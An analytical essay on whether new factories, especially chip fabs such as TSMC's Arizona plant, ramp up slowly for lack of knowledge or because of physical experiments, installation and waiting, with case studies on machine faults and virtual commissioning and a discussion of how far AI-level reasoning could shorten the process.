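# Is the ramp-up of a new plant limited by knowledge or by physical iteration?

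## What happens between a finished plant and full output

A production ramp-up takes a new plant, or an old plant with a new product, from no output to its planned output. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, define it as the period between the end of development and full use of the plant's capacity. Gross and Renner (2010), in *Coordination and Cooperation during Production Ramp-up*, take a fuller definition from the same work, which also requires the plant to meet its cost and quality targets. Under that definition, a factory that runs every machine but throws away half its output is still ramping up.

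Scholars agree less about when the ramp-up starts. Gross and Renner start it at the first production run on machinery close to that of the final line, which suits a car maker putting a new model into an existing factory. In a newly built plant, that choice would leave out months of work before the first product. Such a plant usually receives a process developed elsewhere, so development may be over before the building is finished, and the useful starting point is the day the building is ready for its equipment. Under that definition, the first part of the ramp-up is commissioning, in which technicians check each installed machine, switch it on, and get the machines, utilities and control software to work together.

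Developers give the plant a recipe, the full set of settings, materials and steps for making its product. The yield, the share of units started that come out working, is usually low in a new plant. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, trace the loss to the gap between the written recipe and what happens on the factory floor. Developers write the recipe with highly trained staff, small batches and very good equipment, while the plant has an ordinary workforce, large volumes and machines that often cannot hold the recipe's tolerances. Larger quantities also cause problems of their own, since a chemist who wants 10 kg of a substance instead of 10 g cannot simply multiply every quantity by a thousand. Firms start production before they understand the process well because a new product sells at a good price only for a short time, which Terwiesch and Xu put at under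 a year for many chips and disk drives.

### How a chip factory works

A fab (fabrication plant) makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. Each wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, and each copy is called a die. Machines build the circuits in layers by repeatedly printing a pattern, etching it, adding material and cleaning the surface. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) describes a process of several hundred steps on scores of computer-controlled machines, and the number of steps has grown since. Engineers could adjust about 1,000 variables, and a similar number of environmental conditions in the plant also affected the result. All of these interacted, so their effects did not simply add up.

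Wafers move through the plant in batches, which held 25 or 50 wafers in the fabs Bohn studied, and a large fab could have several thousand batches under way at once. The most expensive machines serve several steps, so a batch returns to them repeatedly, between batches of other products. The plant tests every die, but only at the end of fabrication, so a fault at an early step may go undetected through hundreds of later steps.

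Fabs measure yield in two parts. Line yield is the share of wafers that get through the whole process without breaking or suffering a gross error, and die yield is the share of dice on the surviving wafers that work. The overall yield is the product of the two, so if 95 of every 100 wafers survive and 60% of their dice work, the overall yield is 57%.

A fab's profit depends heavily on yield because most of its costs are fixed. The building, the machines and most of the staff cost about the same however many working chips the fab makes. With the same number of wafers started, a month at 90% yield costs nearly the same as a month at 30% and gives three times as many chips to sell. Bohn calculated that for one product running at 500 wafers a week, one more percentage point of yield would add about 250 wafers' worth of chips a year, or between $250,000 and $2.5 million at the wafer prices of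 the time. A new process can start with very low yields. Bohn cites one product whose overall yield stayed close to zero for several months and another whose yield rose fourteenfold in two years, though the second count began with the earliest prototypes. Better and newer figures are hard to find because chipmakers guard their yield data closely.

Engineers raise the yield through learning cycles, in which they choose a change, run it on real equipment, measure the result and interpret it. In a fab, they usually do this with a split-batch trial. Just before the step in question, they divide an ordinary batch in two, process one half the old way and the other the new way, then recombine the halves and send the batch through the rest of the plant. At the end they compare the average yield of the two halves. However well they chose the change, they have to wait for the finished wafers to learn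 the result, and the trial uses machine time that could have gone to making chips for sale.

Gains also get harder to find. Terwiesch and Xu use a model in which each halving of waste takes roughly the same effort, so going from 75% yield to 87.5% takes about as much effort as going from 50% to 75%. This is an assumption, but it fits what factory managers told Bohn, which was that most single improvements after a product's first year were worth between 0.5% and 3%.

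### The stages, and how they overlap

On paper, the stages follow one another. The owner orders equipment, and technicians install it and check the utilities and controls. The first production runs have a poor yield, which engineers spend some months improving. Then, in qualification, the owner shows that product from the plant's own line meets the specification and will last. Customers commonly want to see this before they place large orders. After qualification, output rises to the plant's full rate.

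In a real plant most of these stages overlap. Specialised equipment has to be ordered long before there is anywhere to put it, because its makers have a backlog. TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs, has applied for a tax break on a possible fab in Texas. The application's rough schedule has construction starting in 2027, commercial operation in 2031 and full operation in 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the planned $22.6 billion, and most of that is budgeted for 2030, the year before the plant would open. TSMC has not committed to building there, so these dates are only plans. They still show that a chipmaker expects to take several years to reach its first sale and about another year to reach full operation.

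Machine installation overlaps with work on the utilities. A fab's clean room, the filtered space where the wafers travel, needs power, very pure water and process gases. At TSMC's Arizona site, these come from separate auxiliary buildings, whose steel frames went up alongside the fab's, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024). Even a fully installed machine can be unusable until its pipes carry gas of the right purity.

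Equipment keeps arriving after production has begun. Hardwareluxx's *Erste Tools in Intels Fab 62 in Arizona* (2026) reports that visitors to Fab 52, an Intel chip plant, found it making processor parts in 2025 while large areas of the floor were still empty, with room for more machines. This is ordinary practice and makes financial sense, because a fab with at least one machine for every step can turn out complete wafers, and the owner can add more machines as orders come in. Each later machine then has to be commissioned separately while the factory is running.

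During a ramp-up, a fab's output rises both because it starts more wafers each month as machines come into use and because it gets more working chips from each wafer as engineers learn. Estimating how much faster a ramp-up could go requires separating these effects, because better engineering does little for a fab that is waiting for machines.

### A recent case: TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, and its project page lists a planned capacity of more than 20,000 wafers a month. The fab makes chips with N4, an advanced process that TSMC also runs in Taiwan, so the plant adopted a process that engineers had developed elsewhere.

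Construction of TSMC's Arizona fab began in April 2021. At the end of 2022, TSMC (2022) still expected production to start in 2024. In July 2023 the company's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that the fab was entering the critical phase of equipment installation with too few skilled workers to do it, and he moved the opening to 2025 (Fierce Sensors, *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*). The stages of the work clearly overlapped, since that October the chief executive, C.C. Wei, described progress on "infrastructure, utilities, and equipment installation issues" together (Amy Edelen, *Phoenix Business Journal*).

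The first engineering wafers, which are used to test the line, went in at the start of April 2024, while the factory was still under construction, according to ABC15 Arizona's *Wafer production underway at TSMC's Phoenix factory*. By October, Fortune (2024) was reporting that yields in Arizona had overtaken those in Taiwan. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC described the yields only as comparable to those of its Taiwanese fabs, and said high-volume production had begun in the fourth quarter of 2024, "earlier than scheduled". That was earlier than the revised schedule, but at the very end of the year TSMC had first named in its 2022 plan.

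By these dates, construction took roughly 27 months before the main equipment phase began. The first test wafers came about nine months later, and volume production began six to eight months after that. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) still described the fab as ramping in July 2026, more than a year and a half after volume production began, although it was contributing to profits by then.

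If yields had already reached the Taiwanese level at the end of 2024, low yield is unlikely to explain why output was still rising in mid-2026. More machines, more customers' products to qualify and growing orders are more likely reasons, though TSMC has published too little to show how much of the time each accounts for. The only delay it has explained, the slip into 2025, came from a shortage of people who could install the machines, not from an unsolved defect.

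TSMC announced in July 2025 that the building for the second fab on the same site was complete, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chipmaker completes second Arizona facility* (2025). TSMC said in its annual report for that year that it was installing facility systems, meaning the plant's supporting services. Chen dates the arrival of the production equipment to the fourth quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware dates volume production to the third quarter of 2027. Based on those dates, volume production starts about two years after the building was finished, and the fab has no production machines for more than half of that time.

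Some of the delay may be deliberate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*, Intel finished the shell of Fab 62, another Arizona plant, well before it began installing machines there in October 2026, and expects the plant to operate by the end of 2028. Hardwareluxx reports that Intel slowed construction at its Ohio site for lack of money. A chipmaker with weak demand or tight finances has little reason to hurry, so a long gap in the schedule does not prove that the work needed that much time.

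When demand is strong, each month of delay in reaching full output means a large loss of production. TSMC estimated in 2022 that its two Arizona fabs would together make over 600,000 wafers a year, for end products worth more than $40 billion. One month of that output is about 50,000 wafers, which would go into over $3 billion of phones, computers and other goods.

### How much of this time is engineering thought?

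Suppose AI made engineering analysis so fast and cheap that a fab could have as many expert process engineers as it wanted, working day and night. How much shorter would the Arizona schedule be? The answer matters well beyond chips because some economists and AI researchers argue that advanced AI could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does today. That growth would require new factories to reach full output quickly, one after another.

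Bohn held that how fast a plant reaches high volume depends on how quickly people detect, diagnose and solve problems on the line. Better thinking ought to shorten that work, which gives some reason to expect it to have a large effect. The Arizona dates are evidence against a large effect, because the longest waits that people outside the company can identify there were for a building, skilled installers and machines.

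The time in a ramp-up is mainly spent on four things, and AI may affect each of them differently. In diagnosis and experiment, engineers look for whatever is keeping the yield down and run trial wafers to check each suspected cause. Curing and burn-in are periods of waiting while concrete hardens or new equipment runs long enough, often under stress, for early failures to appear. Safe-limit testing brings a plant up in steps to the temperatures, pressures and speeds at which it will run, with a check at every step because a mistake could wreck the plant or kill someone. Equipment lead times are the months or years between ordering a machine and receiving it, including both the wait in the supplier's queue and the time it takes to build.

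## What it means for a delay to be limited by knowledge

A useful way to estimate how much time AI could save is to imagine the same ramp-up under two different conditions. Adding up the hours engineers spend on each problem would not show this, because the stages of a ramp-up overlap.

### Two imaginary ramp-ups

Suppose that on the day the building is ready for its equipment, the engineers receive the final setting of every machine and a list of every fault they would otherwise have run into, with its cause and cure. Technicians still have to install the machines and replace the bad parts, and late deliveries are still late. The time this ramp-up takes is physically bound. The knowledge-limited delay is how much longer the real ramp-up takes.

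Now suppose the engineers get no answers but can think without limit. They can read every document, repeat every calculation and weigh every hypothesis in an instant. But they start with only the data that exist that day, and they have to run the plant to learn anything they cannot work out from those data. They choose each experiment as well as anyone could and interpret its result at once.

The ramp-up with unlimited thinking takes at least as long as the one with complete answers, and the gap is the time needed to create knowledge that only running the plant can create. Write $T$ for the length of the real ramp-up, $T_{\text{think}}$ for its length with unlimited thinking and $T_{\text{answers}}$ for its length with complete answers. The knowledge-limited delay then splits in two:

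$$T - T_{\text{answers}} = (T - T_{\text{think}}) + (T_{\text{think}} - T_{\text{answers}})$$

A hypothetical ramp-up takes 18 months, but would take 14 with unlimited thinking and 10 if the engineers already had all the answers. Then 10 months are limited by physical work and 8 by knowledge. Better thinking can save only 4 of those 8 months, because the other 4 are spent on experiments that even a perfect engineer would have to run.

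These are calendar times for the whole ramp-up. If engineers spend three months hunting a defect while the plant waits the same three months for an essential machine, finding the defect on day one does not shorten the ramp-up. The timing of knowledge also matters. An engineer who learns on day one that a pump is too small still has to wait for a bigger one, whereas learning it a year earlier would have put the right pump in the original order. The definition also holds the plant's design fixed, so a plant built with a newly invented, faster-setting concrete counts as a different plant with a shorter physically bound time.

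Advanced AI is much closer to unlimited thinking than to complete answers. It can draw on what people have written down and on any measurements the plant supplies, but it cannot know about an impurity in the plant's gas line that nobody has measured and that has not yet spoiled a wafer.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how much thinking can do without new data. Experts drew its 405 prediction tasks from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025, a date chosen to keep the results out of the models' training data. Each task describes an experiment's set-up and measurements, and respondents predict the outcome. Language models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%.

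The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Both rated how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. This would matter a lot to a plant manager, because a prediction can replace an experiment only if people know they can rely on it.

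I would not rely much on the exact percentages. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer systems have since surpassed. Scientists also tend to publish experiments whose results were uncertain beforehand, so these tasks may be harder than many of the questions engineers have to answer at a new plant.

Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, reviews older research on quality projects at a plant making tire cord, the reinforcing thread inside tires. Waste fell faster after projects that explained why a problem occurred and also worked out on the line how to control it. Projects that produced an explanation without that practical work slowed the improvement. These untested theories often came from central research staff, who had not developed them far enough for full-scale production. The evidence comes from one plant with human theorists, but it suggests that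 having many plausible explanations can do harm if nobody tries them on the equipment.

### Five reasons for waiting

The two imaginary ramp-ups give four classes of delay. A fifth is needed for delays that occur when engineers know the answer but other people do not yet accept it.

| Why the plant is waiting | With unlimited thinking | With complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the plant's own documents or data, unused | Delay goes | Delay goes |
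| Somebody has the answer and nobody has asked | Delay goes if the engineers think to ask | Delay goes |
| Only an experiment can give the answer | Delay shrinks | Delay goes |
| Time passes whatever anyone knows | Delay stays | Delay stays |
| Engineers know the answer but must prove it | Delay stays | Delay stays |

(Where a delay "goes", the plant still needs time to make the repair.)

Getting an answer from somebody who has it can be expensive. von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information sticky when it costs a lot to move it to where it is needed in a usable form. He cites a 1977 study by the economist David Teece of 26 projects that moved a technology to another country. Passing on the know-how, excluding equipment and blueprints, made up 2% to 59% of total project cost, and 19% on average, even though both sides were cooperating.

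Some skills are hard to pass on because people cannot put them into words. Von Hippel uses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's example of swimmers, who stay afloat without knowing the rules they follow. A technician may need weeks of practice to handle a delicate part well, however good the written instructions are. Those weeks count here as physically bound.

When engineers have to prove something, it is somebody else who lacks knowledge. The plant's engineers may be sure that their chips will last, but the customer, insurer or regulator has only their word for it and wants to see a test or a proof-of-performance run. The length of this wait depends on what evidence the other party will accept. A regulator who came to trust a well-tested simulation could shorten it, but giving the plant's engineers more knowledge does not.

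Real delays can be hard to classify as limited by knowledge or by physical iteration. For example, a furnace may run five degrees too hot because its temperature sensor reads five degrees low. If a calibration record in the files shows the error, the engineers have the answer but haven't used it. If a technician noticed the odd readings last week, the engineers haven't asked the person who has the answer. If the sensor drifted after installation and nobody has checked it, the engineers need a new measurement, which is quick to make with a reference thermometer. Nearly all the delay is then the time it takes to suspect the sensor, and an engineer with unlimited time to compare it with other readings would probably suspect it early.

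An unknown contaminant is a much worse case. Lapré describes two scales that Bohn developed for what a plant knows about a variable. Causal knowledge runs from not knowing that the variable affects the product to having a full scientific model of how it does, including its interactions with everything else. Control knowledge runs from not knowing that the variable exists to always holding it at its target. With the bad sensor, the engineers know that temperature matters but fail to control it. With the contaminant, they are at the bottom of both scales. No instrument is recording it because nobody knew to install one. The engineers can list suspects and rank them by likelihood just by thinking, but somebody then has to take samples and run trials.

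The 28-day strength test for concrete can hold up work for two different reasons, depending on what the builder wants to do next. Often the time has to pass regardless, because the concrete is still gaining strength and the builder cannot load it yet. But an engineer who has used the same mix a hundred times may be able to predict the day 28 result on day 7. If the concrete is already strong enough for the next job, and work stops only because a contract demands the test certificate, then the builder is waiting for proof.

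### Two new machines in an electronics factory

*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) gives the most direct count of how often engineers already have the answer to a new plant's problems. It traces the faults in two new machines to the information that would have prevented them.

Both machines helped attach large chips to circuit boards. A factory puts a tiny dot of solder paste wherever a metal leg of the chip will touch the board. The first machine, a solder paste profiler, scans the dots with a laser to check their position, amount and shape. The second, a component placer, is a robot arm with a camera that picks up each chip and sets its legs on the dots. An oven then melts the solder. Separate teams at a large computer maker had developed the machines for the company's own factories. The machines had been in service for 18 months and two years when the study began.

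Von Hippel and Tyre used interviews to identify 27 problems that appeared after the machines reached the factory, were serious enough to repair, and had since been diagnosed. The people involved had known of five in advance. For example, the placer was supposed to handle every board without extra setup, but the developers could not manage this in time and agreed with the users to fix it later. The other 22 surprised everybody. For instance, the placer could not pick up parts with a tilted heat sink on top, because its developers had not known such parts existed.

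For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre asked where the information that could have prevented it had been while the developers were designing the machine.

| Where the information was | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers had it but did not use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| It existed in the factory, but designers did not know it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| It arose after installation, from the machine's users | 1 | 4 | 5 |
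| It arose after installation, from other engineers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 22 |

Someone had the necessary information at the design stage for 15 of the 22 surprises, and for 10 of those 15 the designers had it themselves.

The best-known case concerns yellow circuit boards. The placer's camera finds its position from metal patterns on the board. It worked well in the laboratory on sample boards from the factory, which were all green, but it sometimes failed in the factory. Development engineers went to look and found that the camera could not pick out the metal against light yellow boards. The factory's staff knew that board colours varied but did not realise this would matter to the developers, who had not thought to ask. Von Hippel returned to the case in a later book chapter, *The Problem-Solving Process*, where he argued that the problem was missed because too much information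 about the factory might have turned out to matter, not because anyone had been careless.

In another case, the designers had the information they needed. They knew that the factory would place chips onto solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in their laboratory to avoid the cost of complying with rules on hazardous materials. Once the placer was in the factory, chips slid sideways as the arm pressed them down. The dots of paste were rounded and fairly firm, so a leg that landed on the side of a dot slipped off.

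The information in the remaining seven cases did not exist until the machine was in use. Operators of the placer, for example, found they had to adjust the programmed positions of components very often, and retyping the coordinates each time was slow. They learned to use an obscure command, several menus down, that shifted a part by a given amount, and then asked the developers to make it easier to reach. Until the machine was in use, both operators and designers had assumed that retyping would be enough.

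In all 22 cases, factory staff noticed the problem first, when a machine stopped or performed badly under some condition. Von Hippel and Tyre compare this to how a metalworker levels a surface by rubbing it against a perfectly flat block covered in ink. The ink marks the high spots, so the worker does not have to know in advance where they are. Running a new machine in a factory similarly exposes the places where the machine and the factory do not fit.

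Factory staff noticed most of the mismatches present from the start within one month of installation, while improvements that users thought of came later. Finding the cause took more work. For the same 27 problems, von Hippel reports that the engineers' work moved between the factory and the development laboratory zero to seven times per problem, about twice on average, with a drive of two to three hours each way. No single item of information was hard to carry, but the engineers could not tell which items they needed until they had tried things out.

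These counts are a limited guide to whole plants because they come from two machines in one firm, and from interviews held up to two years after the events. Von Hippel and Tyre included only problems with a known cause. Undiagnosed faults seem the least likely to have had an answer available beforehand, so 15 in 22 is probably too high a share for all faults. The study also counts problems rather than days lost. The share of lost time would be very different if the seven problems that arose later took longer to fix, or if one undiagnosed fault delayed the factory for months. Faults in circuit boards come to light much sooner than faults in a fab, because they occur in front of the operator.

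### Could a tireless reviewer have found the faults?

Von Hippel and Tyre explain that engineers missed so much information that somebody already had because a machine and its factory have a huge number of specific attributes, any of which might interact. A circuit board, for example, has a size, weight, stiffness, chemical make-up, electrical properties and colour, and in this case the problem came from one particular shade of yellow.

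Which attributes matter also depends on the design. Board colour became relevant only when the engineers chose to use a camera, and yellow was a problem only because the camera and lighting they chose could not distinguish the metal from a yellow background. Designers often change such choices as they work, which changes what is worth checking.

This argument is partly about effort, and AI reduces that effort. Suppose a machine has 300 relevant attributes and the factory has another 300, which are invented numbers, giving 90,000 pairs to check. A person who spent five minutes on each pair would need 7,500 hours, or about four working years, and would have to start again after a major design change. An AI reviewer could plausibly check them all overnight and do so again whenever the design changed.

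Von Hippel and Tyre claim only that foresight is complex and costly, not that it is impossible. They list ways to get more of it, such as a more accurate laboratory copy of the factory, systematic fault analysis, experienced engineers and parts already proven in use. They note that designers of nuclear power plants spend heavily on it. If AI makes foresight cheaper, other designers should use more of it too.

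Their cases show what such a reviewer would still need, and the tape is the easiest one. A reviewer comparing the laboratory with the factory would very likely have pointed out that nobody had tested the placer on solder paste. It might not have been able to say whether chips would slip, which depends on the firmness and shape of the paste and on exactly where the legs land. To find out, someone would have had to run a test with real paste, an expense the firm had already avoided once. The reviewer would have turned a surprise in the factory into a planned test in the laboratory, which is a real gain, but the firm would still have needed the test to get the answer.

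With the yellow boards, the reviewer would have had to ask about colour, or look at photographs or purchasing records from the factory. An AI reviewer could send the factory a thousand questions, but people there would need time to answer them. A sensible reviewer would therefore ask only a few dozen, and would need to judge well which ones mattered.

That judgement is the weak point. If the reviewer raised an alarm about one pair in a hundred, it would produce 900 warnings, while the two machines together had only 15 faults that anyone could have foreseen in this way. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part could fail and rate each one for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, so that they can deal with the worst first. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of AI tools for this work, reports that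 language models speed up the drafting and suggest failures people had not listed, but that their ratings are inconsistent and people have to check them. This fits the SciPredict result, where the models could not tell their good predictions from their bad ones.

Newer models may well rank risks better. Language models also have some trouble working out a hidden mechanism from observation alone. Human experts reviewed failed attempts for *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) and found that the models had mostly either overcomplicated the explanation or overlooked something. The experts looked only at failures, and the models were older ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the finding doesn't show how often current models fail.

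The faults that arose after installation are harder still to foresee. Von Hippel and Tyre thought designers were very unlikely to predict them, because other people were changing the factory in ways nobody had planned, but they may have been too pessimistic about some of these faults. In one case, engineers thinned the plastic film on top of the circuit boards to solve an unrelated problem, and the profiler's measurements became unreliable because its laser now passed through the film and reflected off metal inside the board. An AI reviewer that saw every proposed change in the factory and knew how each machine worked might have caught this beforehand. It would have been much harder for it to predict that operators would want a shortcut for moving components, since the operators did not know it themselves.

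In these cases, a very good reviewer could have prevented or shortened up to two-thirds of the surprises if it had been involved while the developers were still designing the machines. A reviewer brought in once the machines were finished could only have sped up the diagnosis.

### Doing the learning in a laboratory

Firms can also create missing knowledge before the plant needs it. Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, called this "learning before doing" and studied it in 23 projects that developed manufacturing processes for drugs, some from traditional chemistry and others from biotechnology. More emphasis on laboratory experiments went with faster process development in the chemical projects but did not seem to shorten development in the biotechnology projects.

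Pisano's explanation is that chemists had deep theoretical and practical knowledge of their processes, so they could learn a lot in the laboratory about how a process would run in a plant. Biotechnology at that time was closer to a craft. Laboratory results carried over poorly, so people had to learn at the production site. He used the idea as the title of a second paper, *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology* (1996).

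The evidence is fairly thin. Pisano studied 23 projects split between two technologies, so he could easily have missed a modest benefit in biotechnology. The projects that did more laboratory work may also have differed in other ways. And he measured how long it took to develop a process, which comes before the ramp-up, so his results apply to a plant's first months only if a better-understood process also starts up faster.

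Learning before doing also depends on experiments. The chemists Pisano studied ran theirs in a laboratory, where experiments are usually cheaper and faster than in a plant, and strong science let them trust a small experiment as a guide to a large one. AI could improve the science in other industries so that small experiments become as reliable there as they are in chemical drugs. But that science first requires data, and in a field where small experiments are a poor guide, much of the data has to come from full-size equipment.

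Chip plants rest on very well-understood physics, but some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the site where they learned it. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that some of this knowledge is effectively lost when a firm moves a new process to another site. They also found that yields rise because of deliberate work to improve them, not simply because a plant has made more wafers. AI can add to this deliberate work, but the work includes the split-batch trials, which engineers at the new site have to run again on their own machines.

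## Finding faults and their causes

When a new machine malfunctions or a plant's yield stays low, engineers do a root-cause analysis, tracing the symptom back to the cause they have to change. Most steps in this analysis require more than reasoning, so AI may save less time on it than one might expect.

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Notice the symptom | A running machine, and a person or sensor watching it |
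| Gather data | Instruments, and often somebody on site |
| List the possible causes | Thought |
| Choose a test that separates them | Thought |
| Run the test | Machine time, and often hands |
| Make the fix | Thought, then hands and perhaps a new part |
| Confirm that the fix worked | Machine time |

Engineers often go round several times. If a test clears every suspect, they have to gather more data and draw up a new list.

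Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds, but only up to a point. Suppose a symptom has 200 equally likely causes and every test gives a yes or a no. The best possible test rules out half the remaining causes, so even a perfect diagnostician needs seven or eight tests ($2^7 = 128$ and $2^8 = 256$). Experience helps because it shows which causes are much more likely than others. A test with a more detailed result, such as a photograph of the inside of the machine, can also rule out more causes at once.

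### A drifting machine, from symptom to fix

*The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) traced what the engineers did about each of the 27 problems behind the earlier count of surprises, and where they did it. The hardest problem involved the solder paste profiler, the machine that scans dots of paste with a laser.

The profiler passed its tests in the laboratory and went to the factory, where users noticed that its Y-axis readings tended to drift. The engineer could not work out the problem from their description over the telephone. She drove to the factory, examined and tested the machine, and found no cause. Back at the laboratory, she discussed the results with outside experts, who suggested a new test routine. She refined it and ran it at the factory, but still could not identify the fault.

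When she went over the new results in the laboratory, she noticed signs that a coupling, which joins two moving parts of the machine, had worn. She returned to the plant, took the machine apart and found the worn coupling. A mechanical specialist at the laboratory helped her work out why it had worn and design a better one. She then went back to install it, and the users watched the machine for some time without seeing the drift again.

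The engineer travelled between the laboratory and the plant seven times. She already knew how to dismantle the machine and what wear looked like, but it took her most of those journeys to suspect the coupling. With unlimited thinking, she might have chosen the right test before her first visit, interpreted it on the spot and opened the machine the same day. She would then have needed three journeys instead of seven: one to find the worn part, one to bring it back and one to install its replacement.

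She would still have had to make the other three journeys unless somebody at the plant did the work for her. Someone also had to make the new coupling, and the users had to run the machine long enough to see whether the drift came back. Tyre and von Hippel did not break the case down into days, so the number of journeys is only a rough guide to how much time better thinking would have saved.

### Why the engineers had to go and look

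The engineers had to visit the plant for 21 of the 27 problems. Tyre and von Hippel counted 61 moves between plant and laboratory. In 53 of them, the engineers mainly observed, tested or handled something that was in only one of the two places. For example, the machine's diagnostic software was at the plant, and the oscilloscopes and microscopes were at the laboratory. Only 8 moves involved working the problem out with somebody else.

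Some clues were also hard to report from a distance. Users of the component placer, the robot arm that sets chips on circuit boards, complained that its placements were slowly drifting out of tolerance. The engineer tried to diagnose the problem by telephone and decided that they must be programming the machine wrongly. They said they were not, and the investigation stalled. When he visited, he saw immediately that two screws on the camera head had come loose.

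The users could easily have checked the screws if the engineer had asked. They had not mentioned the screws because the machine was new to them and they did not know how its parts should look. They watched the quality of the boards and could describe a placement error of a thousandth of an inch. The engineer knew little about how finished boards should look, but he expected those screws to be tight. He said of his visits, "To look and know what I see is exactly what I get paid for!"

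An AI system might well have done better over the telephone. A loose camera mount is an obvious possible cause when a camera-guided machine drifts, and a patient assistant could have asked about it on the first day. The engineer complained that a report like "it's not placing right" could have hundreds of technical causes, so the assistant would still have needed to ask its questions in a sensible order.

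Technology has also removed some reasons for travelling. These engineers relied on the telephone and e-mail. Today a technician can point a phone's camera at the machine while an expert watches, and the expert can often log in to the machine's diagnostic software remotely. These tools help most with noticing and gathering data, but somebody at the machine still has to tighten the screws or pull out the coupling.

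### Faults in control software

Control software is the clearest case of a start-up delay limited by knowledge. Most automated machines run on a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors and valves. If its program is wrong, engineers don't have to wait for a new part. Once they know what the correct program is, they can load it in minutes.

The delay arises because programmers have traditionally been unable to test the program until the machine was in the factory. Virtual commissioning lets them test it on a simulated machine instead. *A Framework for Effective Virtual Commissioning* (Korpai, Szántó and Csapó, 2024) describes two main ways to do this. Engineers can connect the real controller to a plant simulated in real time, or they can simulate the controller as well. In both cases the program receives simulated sensor signals, and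 the engineers check whether the simulated machine does what it should. They can do this while the real machine is still under construction.

Enthusiasts for virtual commissioning repeat a few figures, most of which appear in *Methoden für die virtuelle Inbetriebnahme automatisierter Produktionssysteme* (Wünsch, 2008), a doctoral dissertation from the Technical University of Munich. One set comes from a 1997 report by VDW, the German machine tool builders' association, which puts commissioning at 15% to 25% of the total time for a plant project. According to the report, work on the electrics and controls takes up to 90% of that time, and software faults account for up to 70% of the work on the controls.

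Multiplying the highest shares gives software faults up to 63% of commissioning time, or 9% to 16% of the whole project. Wünsch estimates a slightly lower saving of 8.1% to 13.5% of project time if virtual commissioning removed every software fault. His range implies a software share of 60%, not 70%. In a 1989 source that he cites, commissioning takes 13% of the time to complete an order on average, with a range of 7% to 20%.

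These figures are old, but people still use them. Korpai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commissioning can take up to 25% of project time. The figures describe firms that build production machines, and the total includes months of design and manufacture, so the 25% is not a share of a plant's ramp-up. They are an especially poor guide to chip factories, where suppliers deliver machines with much of their software already proven at other fabs and engineers spend much of their effort on yield.

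### The experiment behind the 75%

The best-known claim is that virtual commissioning cuts the time on site by 75%. realvirtual.io, which sells simulation software, advertises this figure on its *Virtual commissioning software* page and credits a field study by Zäh and Wünsch in Munich. Wünsch also calls the study an experimental field study, but it was small. Sixty developers each wrote and commissioned the control program for a can press with 10 actuators and 17 sensors, a task that took about two and a half hours on average. Thirty had a simulated press to test on and thirty did not.

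When work on the real press began, programs from the group with the simulator met 84% of the requirements on average, compared with 37% for the other group. The simulator group then needed about 75% less time on the real machine. Time on the machine was roughly proportional to the share of requirements still unmet, which was 16% for the simulator group and 63%, about four times as much, for the other group.

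Total time, including the programming, fell by only 15%, so most of the time saved on site had moved to an earlier stage. This can still help a ramp-up a lot, because the programmers can do that work while the plant is waiting for something else. But the 15% leaves out the time spent building the simulator, which the researchers gave to the developers ready-made.

In the original article, *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* (2006), Zäh, Wünsch and two colleagues say they ran an experiment because commissioning is too unpredictable to measure the time saved on a real project. Evidence from real projects is still weak. Schamp, Van De Ginste and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Commissioning of Industrial Control Systems*, cite an earlier test with a very similar result, a 73% cut in real commissioning time, but that test was also small. Siemens, which also sells simulation software, publishes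 a customer's statement that it cut a plant's downtime from nine weeks to three. The claim covers one project, with no comparable project done the old way, and the customer credits faster machine cycles as well as virtual commissioning. A 2025 paper by researchers in Slovakia, *Development and Validation of Digital Twin Behavioural Model for Virtual Commissioning*, concedes that the measurable benefits are often anecdotal or limited to specific projects.

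In one of Wünsch's own industrial cases, the simulation covered a station in a car factory that lifts finished cars off an overhead conveyor and sets them down on a moving floor. It had to handle more than 1,200 signals. The simulation took 48 person-days to build and another 25 to use for testing, and it could save at most 25 person-days on site, or about five weeks. It therefore took more labour than it could save, although Wünsch expected later projects to reuse parts of the model. The factory would still benefit if five weeks of lost car production cost more than 48 days of an engineer's time.

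### What a simulated plant cannot show

Wünsch's dissertation reports that the engineer who had commissioned the conveyor controls at a brickworks reviewed the program changes made on site and found that only 13% had to be made there. The dissertation also cites a 1990 estimate that simulation could check about 80% of a control program's functions in advance. The rest is mostly adjusting motors and sensors, which depends on how they behave once installed.

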